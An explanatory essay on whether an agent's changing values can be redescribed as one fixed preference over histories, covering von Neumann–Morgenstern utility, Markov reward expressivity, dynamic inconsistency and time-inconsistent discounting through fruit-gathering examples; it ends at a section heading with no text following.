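# Can every change in an agent's values be redescribed as one fixed preference over histories?

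## What does the claim say?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences should guide its choices. Its standard tool is the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. Decision theorists usually take the agent's preferences as given, but people's aims do seem to shift. A girl who lives for football at fifteen may care far more about music at thirty. We could say that her values changed, or that she has always had the same preference over whole lives and ranks highest those with football early and music later. Replacing a description of changing values with a single fixed preference of this kind is a redescription.

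Philosophers, people who work on AI safety and economists who study changing tastes have all argued over when a change in values can be redescribed as one fixed preference over histories, and whether the redescription matters. They often have different claims in mind, which are hard to tell apart without some vocabulary.

### Histories, states and policies

A history, which some writers call a "trajectory", is a complete course of events, including what the agent does. A state is a snapshot of the world at one moment. For example, the state at noon on Tuesday might include a basket of ten apples, while the history also includes how the apples got there and who eats them on Wednesday.

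In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define a history as an alternating sequence of observations and actions. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible partial history, including those that never occur. The policy and the environment together determine which history occurs or, where chance plays a part, how probable each history is. Bowling and colleagues keep the agent's goals separate from the policy and the environment. A goal concerns which histories are desirable, and the environment only limits which of them can happen.

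An agent's values change when it ranks the same histories differently at two times, for some reason other than having learned something. A shopper who puts back a bag of apples on finding it rotten has not changed values in this sense, and still likes good apples as much as before. A complete history already includes whether the bag is rotten, so the discovery changes what the shopper expects from buying it but not how the shopper ranks histories.

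Preferences over states differ importantly from preferences over histories. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist considers an agent that cares only about which state it is in. Such an agent cannot care about the order in which it visits states, or about being in a particular state on a particular day. To model an agent that does care about these things, one has to add information to each state, so that "in A" becomes "in A, having arrived by a particular route". If one adds enough, each state includes the entire past.

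The same post gives an example of how inferring values from behaviour can go wrong. Suppose an agent prefers state C to A and A to B, and the only way from A to C is through B. If the agent can plan, it will move from A to B to reach C. An observer who assumed that every move was to a better state would conclude that the agent prefers B to A. If the agent had only just thought of the route, the observer would also conclude that its preferences had changed. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the agent still prefers A to B and only its plan has changed.

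### Utility and the four axioms

A utility function over histories assigns one number to each complete history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), if there are finitely many options and no uncertainty, such a function exists whenever the agent can rank all the options without going in a circle. In this case, the numbers show only how the options rank. A history with utility 4 is better than one with utility 2, but that doesn't mean it is twice as good.

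Uncertainty calls for more. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and here the outcomes are histories. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

A fair coin toss between a history worth 20 and a history worth 10 has an expected utility of 15. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility.

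John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly which preferences fit this pattern. Their four axioms are:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
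- **Independence:** if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still prefers it when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- **Continuity:** if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good, for the agent, as the one in between.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The last two axioms make the size of the numbers meaningful. If an agent is indifferent between a history and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of its favourite history and a one-quarter chance of its least favourite, then that history's utility is three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest.

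The theorem does not require the outcomes to be histories. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the alternatives in *Aggregating utility across time* (2024). One is to give each stage of a life or a game its own utility and add them up. A life of eleven barely tolerable stages, worth 1 each, then beats a short and happy life with a single stage worth 10, although it is surely not irrational to prefer the short one. Worse, the ranking depends on the zero point, which is supposed to be arbitrary. Subtracting 2 from every stage gives the long life −11 and the short one 8. Another alternative is to score only how things end, but a chess player may prefer some won games to others. Schwarz settles on the entire sequence of stages as the outcome, and its utility measures how much the agent prefers that sequence to others.

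He then raises the objection that preferences over sequences can themselves change, and answers that the relevant preferences are those the agent has when choosing. This is consistent with the axioms, which constrain a single set of preferences and contain no reference to dates. An agent can satisfy all four axioms on both Monday and Tuesday with a different utility function each day. The theorem guarantees a function for each day but does not establish whether one function could serve for both.

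### Two fruit gatherers

A fixed function over histories can favour different things at different times. The post *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends. This preference is time-indexed, meaning that it stays fixed but favours different things at different dates. The post also describes someone who gets bored and wants oranges if, and only if, the week so far has been all apples. That preference depends on the past as well as the date, and a single function over histories can represent it too.

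Boredom is harder to represent with a function of states. Bowling and colleagues point out that any utility function over histories can be turned into a running reward, where the reward for each step is the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on everything that came before the step. To guarantee a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, they need a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, roughly, adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the gap in preference between them but may never reverse it. The bored eater violates the axiom, because a week of apples reverses their preference between an apple and an orange. To represent that preference, the state must include a record of past meals, whereas the date is enough for the weekend eater.

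Suppose an agent can gather ten fruits a day for two days. It gathers ten apples on day 1 and ten pears on day 2. Two quite different kinds of agent could behave this way.

Agent A has one fixed utility function: apples gathered on day 1 plus pears gathered on day 2. Agent B has no such function. On day 1 it wants as many apples as possible over both days, and on day 2 it wants as many pears as possible over both days. The utilities of the four simplest histories, in which the agent gathers only one kind of fruit each day, are these:

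| Day 1, then day 2 | Agent A, both days | Agent B, on day 1 | Agent B, on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| apples, apples | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| apples, pears | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| pears, apples | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| pears, pears | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Agent A does what it has wanted from the start and gets its best possible history. Agent B gathers apples on day 1 because every apple counts towards its total, whatever it expects to happen the next day. By day 2 the apples are in the basket, but it now wants pears, so it gathers ten. It ends up with a history that it ranks in the middle on both days.

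Both agents have the same record. They also have the same policy if they can only gather fruit, since each would gather pears on day 2 whatever had happened on day 1. To tell them apart, we would have to give them a different kind of choice, such as a chance on day 1 to settle what happens on day 2.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The agent had one fixed preference all along" can mean at least three things, and the two gatherers show how far apart they are.

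The weakest version of the claim is that some fixed utility function makes the agent's behaviour optimal. This is true of both A and B. A function that adds apples on day 1 to pears on day 2 assigns 20 to the history they both produced, and no other history scores higher. This version places no condition on the agent's internal workings or on what it would have said if asked.

A more demanding claim is that a single ordering of histories matches the agent's preferences at every time. This holds for agent A but not for agent B as described, because B ranks two days of apples above two days of pears on day 1 and reverses that ranking on day 2. The function that fits B's behaviour ranks histories differently from B on both days.

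The strongest claim is that the agent actually has such a preference and acts from it. A creature that gathered fruit by pure reflex might produce the same record as A, and its behavior might be consistent with some ordering of histories, but that ordering would not be why the creature gathered apples.

How large these gaps seem depends on what one means by a preference. Many economists have treated preferences as only patterns of choice or dispositions to choose. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Completeness holds automatically because the agent has to choose something. The claim about motivation then adds little. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. An agent may then have no view about some pairs of options, and a function that fits its choices may correspond to nothing in its mind. The distinction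 between A and B relies on this second view, or at least on dispositions to make choices that neither of them has yet faced.

Changing tastes, however, do not always defeat the claim about rankings. The post on apples and oranges describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly expects to want apples again. If asked today to choose for both days, this person would choose apples twice and regret it tomorrow. But the person might also have a lasting wish to get whatever they want at the time. Someone with that wish and a correct forecast would rank "apples, then oranges" first on both days. Agent B has no such wish. On day 1 it wants apples for both days, and it would still want them if it knew what it would want on day 2.

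Some people do hold the strong view about everyone. One participant in a forum discussion suspected that "it never makes sense to model a utility function as changing over time", because people do not know their own unchanging utility function in every detail, and what looks like a new want is the discovery of an old one. Others objected that a baby is becoming someone, not finding out who it already was, and that a utility function, like a set of probabilities, may describe a state of mind at a single moment. The objection seems right for agent B. If its wish for pears were a discovery, it would have been mistaken on day 1 about what it wanted, and nothing in the example supports that. Perhaps many human cases are different, but that would have to be shown case by case, since it does not follow from the existence of a function that fits.

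Alignment theorists, who study how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, disagree about this because many arguments about the danger of advanced AI start from an expected utility maximiser with a fixed goal. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), nostalgebraist asks why a capable AI should have such a goal when human goals change, and argues that fixed-goal agents are inevitably hard to align in ways that others might not be. Rohin Shah objects in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any policy maximises some utility function over histories, so calling a system a utility maximiser does not show that it is pursuing a goal.

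## Can any behaviour be made optimal for one fixed utility function?

Any deterministic policy, meaning one that gives exactly one action after every partial history, is optimal for some fixed utility function. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives an agent 1 point at each step if it takes the action that the policy would take after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy therefore gets the maximum score at every step.

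### Points for following the policy

Shah did not claim to have invented this, and pointed to the bottom of page 6 of an earlier paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by maximising numerical rewards. To show that a suitable reward exists for an agent that behaves as its user intends, it takes the set H of all histories in which the agent behaves well, and rewards the agent at intervals for as long as its own history belongs to H. The paper calls this example trivial, and warns that a reward may exist in theory and still be too complex for a trained model to represent, or to learn from a reasonable amount of data.

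The two versions differ in how they treat a wrong action. For Leike and colleagues, one wrong action permanently removes the history from H. Under Shah's scheme, an agent that breaks the policy loses one point and can then resume earning points for obeying it. One of the paper's authors raised this in a comment on Shah's post. If the agent can affect how long the episode lasts, it may score higher under Shah's scheme by breaking the policy once to keep the episode going.

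Suppose a gatherer can spend up to five days in the orchard and can end the episode at any time by going home. Its policy is to go home on day 1, and to gather apples on every later day if it is still there. If it follows the policy, it gets 1 point for going home. If it gathers apples on all five days instead, it gets 0 for day 1 and 1 for each of the next four days, for a total of 4. So under Shah's points, staying is better than following the policy. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed episodes that never end, where both versions work.

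The repair is to give a single score to the whole history:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Going home on day 1 now scores 1, and staying scores 0 whatever the gatherer does afterwards.

This all-or-nothing function makes the policy optimal in every environment, including those where chance plays a part. The environment determines what the agent observes, but the policy prescribes an action for every possible observation. An agent that follows it therefore never departs from it, and has an expected utility of exactly 1. For any other policy σ,

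EU(σ) = 1 × P(σ never departs) + 0 × P(σ departs at some point) = P(σ never departs).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no policy does better. Another policy can do equally well only if it has no chance of departing from the original in that environment, so the two can differ only after partial histories that never occur there.

Under this repair, a gatherer that picks apples on day 1 by mistake loses its only point, and nothing it does later changes its score. We can avoid this by keeping Shah's daily points but making each day worth a third of the day before. In the five-day example, going home scores 1, while staying scores 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + 1/81, or about 0.49. Following the policy is always best, even after a mistake, because all the later days together are worth less than today.

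### The two gatherers again

Agents A and B from the two-day example have the same policy, which is to gather apples on day 1 and then pears on day 2, whatever happened on day 1. There are four possible sequences of actions:

| Day 1, then day 2 | Shah's points | All-or-nothing function |
|---|---|---|
| apples, apples | 1 | 0 |
| apples, pears | 2 | 1 |
| pears, apples | 0 | 0 |
| pears, pears | 1 | 0 |

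Both functions rank "apples, pears" first, so both make the policy optimal. Shah's points are agent A's own utilities divided by ten. They are very different from agent B's utilities, since B ranks two days of apples first on day 1 and two days of pears first on day 2. The all-or-nothing function matches neither agent's preferences. We could make it fit a gatherer that picked pears first and apples second just by moving the 1 down a row.

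### Ties and constant functions

The proof doesn't cover policies that randomise. Suppose a gatherer picks apples on day 1 and tosses a coin on day 2 to choose between apples and pears. Its expected utility is halfway between the utilities of "apples, apples" and "apples, pears". Always picking the better fruit on day 2 would do at least as well, so the coin-tosser can be optimal only if the two histories have equal utility.

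The same goes for any policy that randomises. Someone playing rock, paper, scissors has good reason to choose moves at random, because it makes them unpredictable. But a history contains only the moves that were played, not the odds of each, so no utility function over histories can reward the randomness itself. The proof does apply if the random choices are all made beforehand. In one of Shah's examples, an agent follows a policy with a randomly generated action for every history. Once those actions have been generated, the policy is deterministic.

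A much simpler way to make behaviour optimal is also available, which is to use a utility function that gives every history the same number. Every policy is then optimal, including choosing by coin toss, so "Some utility function makes this behaviour optimal" is true of any behaviour. We could rule out constant functions by requiring the agent's actual history, "apples, pears", to rank strictly above the others, but there would still be six ways to rank the other three histories without ties, and more if ties are allowed.

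A stricter test is whether a function ranks all policies correctly, not just the best one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prefer this test because training in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy, so a useful reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

Utility functions over histories can fail this test. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) consider preferences between probability distributions over complete histories. They use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to show that a reward that may depend on the past can express these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy the theorem's four axioms.

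One of their examples is an agent that will not accept any chance of a particular disaster. Among options with no such chance, it maximises average utility. Among the rest, it cares only about how likely the disaster is. This agent prefers a good day to a dull day, but is indifferent between them if each carries a 1% chance of disaster. That violates Independence, so no reward expresses its preferences. Yet it still has a best policy, and if that policy is deterministic, the all-or-nothing function makes it optimal but does not match the agent's ranking of the alternatives.

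### When the function can depend on less

The all-or-nothing function works only if the history includes the agent's own actions. If a utility function can depend only on what the agent observes, two policies that lead to the same observations get the same score. For example, if our gatherer drops its fruit into sealed crates and never observes which kind it picked, no function of its observations can favour apples over pears.

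Some risky actions also can't be made strictly best if utility depends only on observations. For example, an agent might have one lever that turns on a red light, one that turns on a green light, and one that turns on either with equal probability. If only the light matters, the third lever is worth the average of the other two, so it can never be strictly best. A utility function that includes actions can make it best by rewarding the pull itself. These limits disappear if each observation includes the action the agent has just taken.

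Alexander Turner has compared the two kinds of function by the behaviour they typically favour. In Turner's example, an agent looks at a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 at the start, nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. With four pixels and three steps, the agent can still bring about 4 × 4 = 16 different sequences of images if it starts with pixel 2, but only one if it starts with pixel 1.

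If each sequence of images is given a random utility, the best of the 16 sequences beats the frozen one 16 times out of 17, so most utility functions over observations favour pixel 2 over pixel 1. This advantage disappears when the function also includes actions, because the agent can still act in 16 different ways after freezing the image, and each of them now has its own utility.

Turner concludes in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (2021) that knowing an agent satisfies the axioms over histories of actions and observations tells us nothing about what it will do. The argument counts all reshufflings of a utility function equally, but the utility functions of real systems may not be spread out this way. In 2023 Turner called the pixel result technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, partly because real policies are not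 optimal.

A function of the final state leaves out even more. "Apples, pears" and "pears, apples" both end with ten apples and ten pears in the basket. Any function of the final basket gives them the same score, so it can't make gathering apples first better than gathering pears first.

A Markov reward can do better than this, because the agent collects a number at every step and the total can depend on the states along the way. But the number for one step cannot depend on earlier steps, so a lot turns on what the state includes. Suppose the state is simply "in the orchard", without the date or the contents of the basket. Let a be the reward for a day of apples and p the reward for a day of pears. The four totals are:

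- apples, apples: 2a
- apples, pears: a + p
- pears, apples: p + a
- pears, pears: 2p

"Apples, pears" does as well as two days of apples only if p is at least as large as a, and as well as two days of pears only if a is at least as large as p. So a must equal p, and then all four histories tie. If the state includes the date, the reward can be 1 for apples on day 1, 1 for pears on day 2 and 0 for anything else, which makes "apples, pears" the only optimal history. This is a smaller version of agent A's utility function.

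Skalse and Abate find that a Markov reward can make any deterministic, stationary policy optimal, meaning any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Shah's reward shows this for environments that never end. It gives the agent 1 for taking the policy's action in each state and 0 for any other action.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who has a task in mind and writes a reward function for an agent that maximises reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of some fixed length. For each kind, they prove that there is at least one task and environment for which no Markov reward works.

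In one of their examples, Bob has two states and two actions, and should choose each action in exactly one state. We can turn this into a problem about fruit by letting the state be the date. Alice wants ten apples on one day and ten pears on the other, in either order. "Apples, pears" and "pears, apples" should be equally good, and two days of the same fruit should be worse.

Let V be the total reward for a plan. The reward for each day depends only on the date and the fruit, so

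V(apples, pears) + V(pears, apples) = V(apples, apples) + V(pears, pears).

Both sides add up the same four daily rewards. Suppose the two mixed plans both reach the highest possible total, M. Then both sides equal 2M. Neither plan on the right can be worth more than M, so each is worth exactly M. Any Markov reward that makes both of Alice's favourite plans optimal therefore makes twenty apples, or twenty pears, optimal as well. A utility function over histories can avoid this by assigning 1 to each mixed plan and 0 to the others.

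Some tasks become possible if the acceptable plans don't have to be equally good. Suppose Alice wants apples on at least one day. By the same equation, no Markov reward can make all three acceptable plans optimal without making two days of pears optimal too. But a reward of 1 for each day of apples and 0 for each day of pears gives the acceptable plans totals of 2, 1 and 1, and gives two days of pears a total of 0. Allowing unequal values doesn't help if Alice wants two different fruits, because if both mixed plans were better than both of the others, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right.

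Abel and colleagues also checked whether these failures are rare. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each version of the experiment. In nearly all versions, some of the sets had no Markov reward that expressed them. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. The same all-or-nothing function works in every environment.

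Another of their counterexamples seems less serious. Alice accepts one policy and rejects another, although the two differ only in a state Bob never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that such policies produce exactly the same histories, so a preference over histories cannot distinguish them. The all-or-nothing function cannot distinguish them either.

### The condition for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues also work out exactly which preferences over histories a Markov reward can express. Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let t·h be the history that starts with t and continues with h. They prove that preferences satisfy the four standard axioms and their fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, if and only if there is a utility function of the form

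u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the history after that step counts. The empty history has a utility of 0.

The formula shows why putting the same step in front of two histories, h and k, can never reverse the preference between them. The reward for the step cancels out when we subtract one from the other:

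u(t·h) − u(t·k) = γ(t)[u(h) − u(k)].

Since γ(t) is never negative, the difference either keeps its sign or becomes zero. Alice's wish for two different fruits violates this condition. If she has apples on day 1, she prefers pears on day 2, so pears on day 2 must have the higher utility, but if she has pears on day 1, she prefers apples on day 2, which requires the opposite. No choice of γ can satisfy both.

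The theorem also helps explain why so many functions fit the gatherers' behaviour. A full set of preferences that satisfies the five axioms, together with its γ, determines the reward except for the unit of measurement. But from an agent's behaviour alone, we can tell only which history it chose, not how it ranks the rest.

A Markov reward also cannot express several ordinary goals. A gatherer that wants the smaller of its two piles of fruit to be as large as possible needs to know what it has already picked. A cautious agent may gamble only after it has collected enough to be safe. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless later rewards count for much less than earlier ones, no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse utility functions across all possible histories.

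They also discuss instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In one known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can return and reward it for staying in them. But no single reward captures the instruction in every environment. Basing the reward on the agent's whole history wouldn't solve this, because a history doesn't record where else the agent could have gone.

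### Putting the past into the state

If a goal does depend only on what happened, a Markov reward can express it once the state includes enough of the past. In Alice's case, the state on day 2 only needs to include the fruit from day 1. The reward on day 2 can then be 1 if the new fruit is different and 0 if it is the same. If the state includes everything that has happened so far, any utility function over complete histories of limited length can be written as a Markov reward. The agent receives nothing until the last step, then gets the utility of the whole history.

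This can require a huge number of states. Over 30 days with two kinds of fruit, there are 30 possible states if the state includes only the date, 59 if it also includes the previous day's fruit, and more than a billion if it includes the full record of what the gatherer has picked. Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as one reason to focus on Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the entire past.

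A short record of the past is often enough to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, which store just enough about the past to do this. In a mining example, the machine records which metal the agent has collected and later gives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that values both work and play but discounts future play more steeply. Working forever is worth 3.00 to this agent, playing forever 1.00, and playing once before working forever 3.20. The best plan is to play exactly once, but an agent with only one state cannot carry it out because it cannot tell whether it has already played. It faces the same choice every day, puts off work each time and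 ends up playing forever. Pitis shows that expanding the state with one extra parameter for each objective makes the reward Markov again, and an agent that plans today to work tomorrow still wants to work when tomorrow comes.

How much to put into the state is partly a question of convenience. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward functions to sentences in a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. On this account, a reward function's meaning is the preference over policies that it expresses, so two functions with different numbers can mean the same thing. Among goal languages, Markov rewards express relatively little, but they make it easy to calculate the best plan step by step. Goals that put one aim strictly ahead of another go beyond what Markov rewards can express, and Abel and Ho list them as unsuited to this step-by-step calculation.

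On this account, agent A's utility function and the all-or-nothing function have different meanings. Both rank apples followed by pears first, but they rank the other three histories differently. For example, agent A prefers apples on both days to pears followed by apples, whereas the all-or-nothing function gives both histories 0.

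## When do changing preferences fail to fit one ordering of histories?

If an agent ranks history x above history y on Monday and y above x on Tuesday, no single ordering of histories matches both rankings. Putting x first contradicts Tuesday's ranking, putting y first contradicts Monday's, and a tie contradicts both. The all-or-nothing function from the previous section doesn't help, because it fits only the agent's behaviour, not its rankings.

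One run of behaviour can never show such a reversal. Suppose an agent orders apples on Monday for delivery on Wednesday, then pays a small fee on Tuesday to switch to pears. An agent that had wanted exactly this history from the start, including the first order and the fee, would have done the same, even though the switch looks like a change in preference. To find out what the agent preferred on Monday, we would need to know what it would have chosen if Monday's choice had been final, but then the same run could not have included a choice on Tuesday.

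We can learn more by comparing what the agent would do in different decision trees. A decision tree is a diagram of the points where an agent chooses, its options at each point and the outcomes they lead to. Two trees can have the same outcomes but place the choices at different times. An agent with one fixed ordering reaches its favourite outcome in both trees, but an agent whose ordering changes along the way may not.

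### The potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, restates an example that he analysed in 1976. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Before trying it, the person ranks the possible outcomes like this:

try and stop > never try > addiction

After trying the drug, the person prefers addiction to stopping. They can no longer choose never to have tried it, so only the ranking of the other two outcomes matters.

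A naive agent expects its present preferences to last. It tries the drug, planning to stop, but then no longer wants to stop and ends up addicted, the outcome it originally ranked last. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not stop, so it rules out "try and stop", compares the two remaining outcomes, and never tries the drug. The economist Robert Strotz described this strategy in the 1950s as choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow.

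Hammond describes the sophisticated agent as realising that it is in a game with two players, one who chooses before the drug and one who chooses after. *Aggregating utility across time* also favours treating one's future self like a different agent. The agent then treats later choices as part of its circumstances, like the weather, and every decision problem reduces to a single choice made now.

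Now suppose the agent makes one choice at the start that settles everything. For example, it could take the drug in a clinic that will not supply a second dose. Hammond compares this to Odysseus, who arranged to hear the Sirens without being able to steer his ship onto the rocks. The possible outcomes are the same as before, but both kinds of agent now choose differently:

| | Chooses again after trying | Settles everything at the start |
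|---|---|---|
| Naive agent | addiction | try and stop |
| Sophisticated agent | never try | try and stop |

No strict ordering of the three outcomes fits either row. For the sophisticated agent, "never try" would have to come first in one tree and "try and stop" in the other. Treating the two as tied doesn't work either, because a sophisticated agent would pay for a place in the clinic, and an agent indifferent between the two would have no reason to.

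One ordering does fit the sophisticated agent if each history also records which tree the agent faced. There are then two ways to try and stop, and the ordering is:

stop when bound > never try > addiction > stop when free

An agent with this ordering avoids the drug if it would be free to keep taking it, and goes to the clinic if it can. Whether we may split outcomes this way is a separate question. Without the split, the two trees rule out any fixed ordering that ranks "try and stop" strictly above or below "never try".

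This test only works if agents act on their current preferences. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, also describes resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed. A resolute agent chooses the plan it likes best at the start and sticks to it, even if it later prefers something else. It would try the drug and stop in both trees. Its choices fit its original ordering, although its preference between stopping and addiction has reversed.

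### Hammond's condition for one ordering

Hammond's later work gives conditions under which an agent's choices across all trees fit one ordering. There are three:

- The agent has some way of behaving at every choice point in every finite tree, whichever of the outcomes the tree leads to.
- At each choice point, the agent behaves as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- The outcomes that the agent accepts depend only on which outcomes are available, and not on how the tree arranges the choices.

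To see why these conditions are enough, suppose an agent offered all three drug outcomes in a single choice picks "try and stop". By the third condition, it must reach the same outcome when it has to choose again after trying, so it must stop at that point. By the second condition, it would also stop if stopping and addiction were the only options it had ever faced. So the outcome it picks from all three is also the one it picks from any pair that includes it.

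The same argument works for any three outcomes, so it rules out cycles. Suppose an agent picked apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples. Whatever it picked from all three would lose to one of the others in a pair, which the argument rules out. So if the agent always picks exactly one outcome, its choices from pairs form an ordering, and it always picks the highest available outcome in that ordering. Hammond's version also allows ties.

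Both addicts violate the third condition, since each reaches different outcomes when the choices come at different times. Even the naive addict satisfies the second, because once it has tried the drug it continues, whether or not we count the earlier choice as part of its problem. Hammond calls the second condition "dynamic consistency" and says it is almost a tautology. Most writers use the term for a stronger condition, that an agent still wants to carry out the plan it earlier judged best. The naive addict does not meet that condition.

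### Money now or later

The addict's preferences change because of the drug, but preferences can also reverse just because time passes. In 1955, Strotz showed that this can happen to people who give less weight to rewards that are further away. Suppose someone divides the value of each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. They can have 100 dollars on day 30 or 110 dollars on day 31:

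| | 100 on day 30 | 110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Value on day 0 | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 |
| Value on day 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |

On day 0 this person prefers to wait for the larger sum. The preference weakens as the date approaches, turns to indifference when the 100 dollars is nine days away, and then reverses. The person has learned nothing new about either history, so no single ordering matches their preferences on both day 0 and day 30.

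Which ways of discounting avoid this? Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a complete answer. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent gives on day k to a reward on day t. They prove that the agent never changes its plans, in any environment, if and only if the weights on each later day are a multiple of the weights on day 1:

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

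A choice between two rewards depends only on the ratio of their weights, so multiplying all the weights by the same number changes no choices. If the ratio changes from one day to another, the choice between some pair of rewards will change too. In the example, a reward on day 31 counts 31/32 as much as one on day 30 when seen from day 0, but only half as much when seen from day 30. If the day 31 reward is between about 103 and 200 dollars, the person will therefore plan on day 0 to wait for it, but on day 30 will take the 100 dollars instead.

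If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the condition requires each extra day of waiting to multiply the weight by the same factor, as Strotz had also found. With a factor of 0.95, the 110 dollars is worth 4.5% more than the 100 dollars on both day 0 and day 30, so the person always waits. With a factor of 0.9, it is worth 1% less, so the person always takes the 100 dollars.

But the weights can follow any pattern if they are attached to calendar dates. Suppose the person gives each reward a weight of 1/(1 + date) and never recalculates it. On day 30, the 100 dollars still has a weight of 1/31 and the 110 dollars 1/32, so the person waits. This time-indexed preference gives later dates less weight, but its ranking of any two histories never changes as time passes.

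Lattimore and Hutter also show how badly inconsistent discounting can turn out. An agent can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on, but only once. It cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. At every step it prefers to wait one more step for the slightly larger reward, so it waits forever and gets nothing. The all-or-nothing function makes this behaviour optimal by ranking "wait forever" above every other history, even though the agent itself never ranks it higher than joint last.

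The two also prove that an agent loses little, by the standards of its first day, if its weights shift only slightly from day to day and the total shift stays small. Rounding errors will not make a computer that discounts by a constant factor wait forever.

### When the reversal stays hidden

According to Lotito's summary of Hammond's 1976 paper, naive and sophisticated choice coincide, and are coherent, only when there is no inconsistency of this kind. But in a limited set of problems, the two can coincide even when preferences reverse, and one fixed function may then fit everything the agent does.

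Agent B, the fruit gatherer that wants apples on day 1 and pears on day 2, gathers apples on day 1 whatever it expects to do on day 2. It therefore behaves the same way whether it is naive or sophisticated, and agent A's fixed function fits its behaviour.

A binding contract, signed on day 1, for what each agent will gather on both days would distinguish the two agents. Agent B would sign for apples on both days, which it values at 20 on day 1. Agent A would sign for apples and then pears. The four possible histories are the same as before, so the only change is when the agents choose.

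Selden and Wei (2015) study a similar problem in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*. Their consumer spreads a budget over three periods and ranks the options for the last two differently once the first is over. They call the plan effectively consistent if naive and sophisticated choice agree at all prices and budgets and one unchanging utility function explains the purchases.

Suppose a shopper has 12 coins to spend on fruit over three days, and each fruit costs one coin. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the amounts of fruit bought on each day. The shopper's utility functions on the first two days are:

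- Day 1: ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃
- Day 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

With logarithms like these, the best way to divide a budget is in proportion to the weights. On day 1 the shopper plans to buy 6, 3 and 3 fruits. On day 2 there are 6 coins left, and today now counts twice as much as tomorrow, so the shopper buys 4 fruits and leaves 2 coins for day 3. A sophisticated shopper foresees this but still buys 6 fruits on day 1, because the best amount to spend that day doesn't depend on how the rest is divided. Both shoppers end up with 6, 4 and 2. So does a shopper whose tastes never change and who always maximises

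ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃.

The agreement holds at any prices and any budget, because the share that the shopper spends on each day stays the same. Selden and Wei credit earlier economists with this logarithmic case and show that the result is more general. They give two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that both utility functions have the form

f(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃),

where g is the same in both but f may differ. The first day's consumption then matters only by scaling up the other two. As a result, how much to spend on day 1 does not depend on later prices or on the change in tastes, and the unchanging function is simply the one that uses the second f. The other condition involves quasilinear utility functions, which rise in a straight line with consumption in one period.

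The fit depends on letting the shopper divide the remaining coins again on day 2. If a shop made everyone order for all three days on day 1, our shopper would order 6, 3 and 3, while the shopper with unchanging tastes would order 6, 4 and 2. "Effectively consistent" therefore describes purchases in a market where shoppers can revise their plans each day. Our shopper still ranks these two orders differently on day 1 and day 2.

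### Preferences over menus
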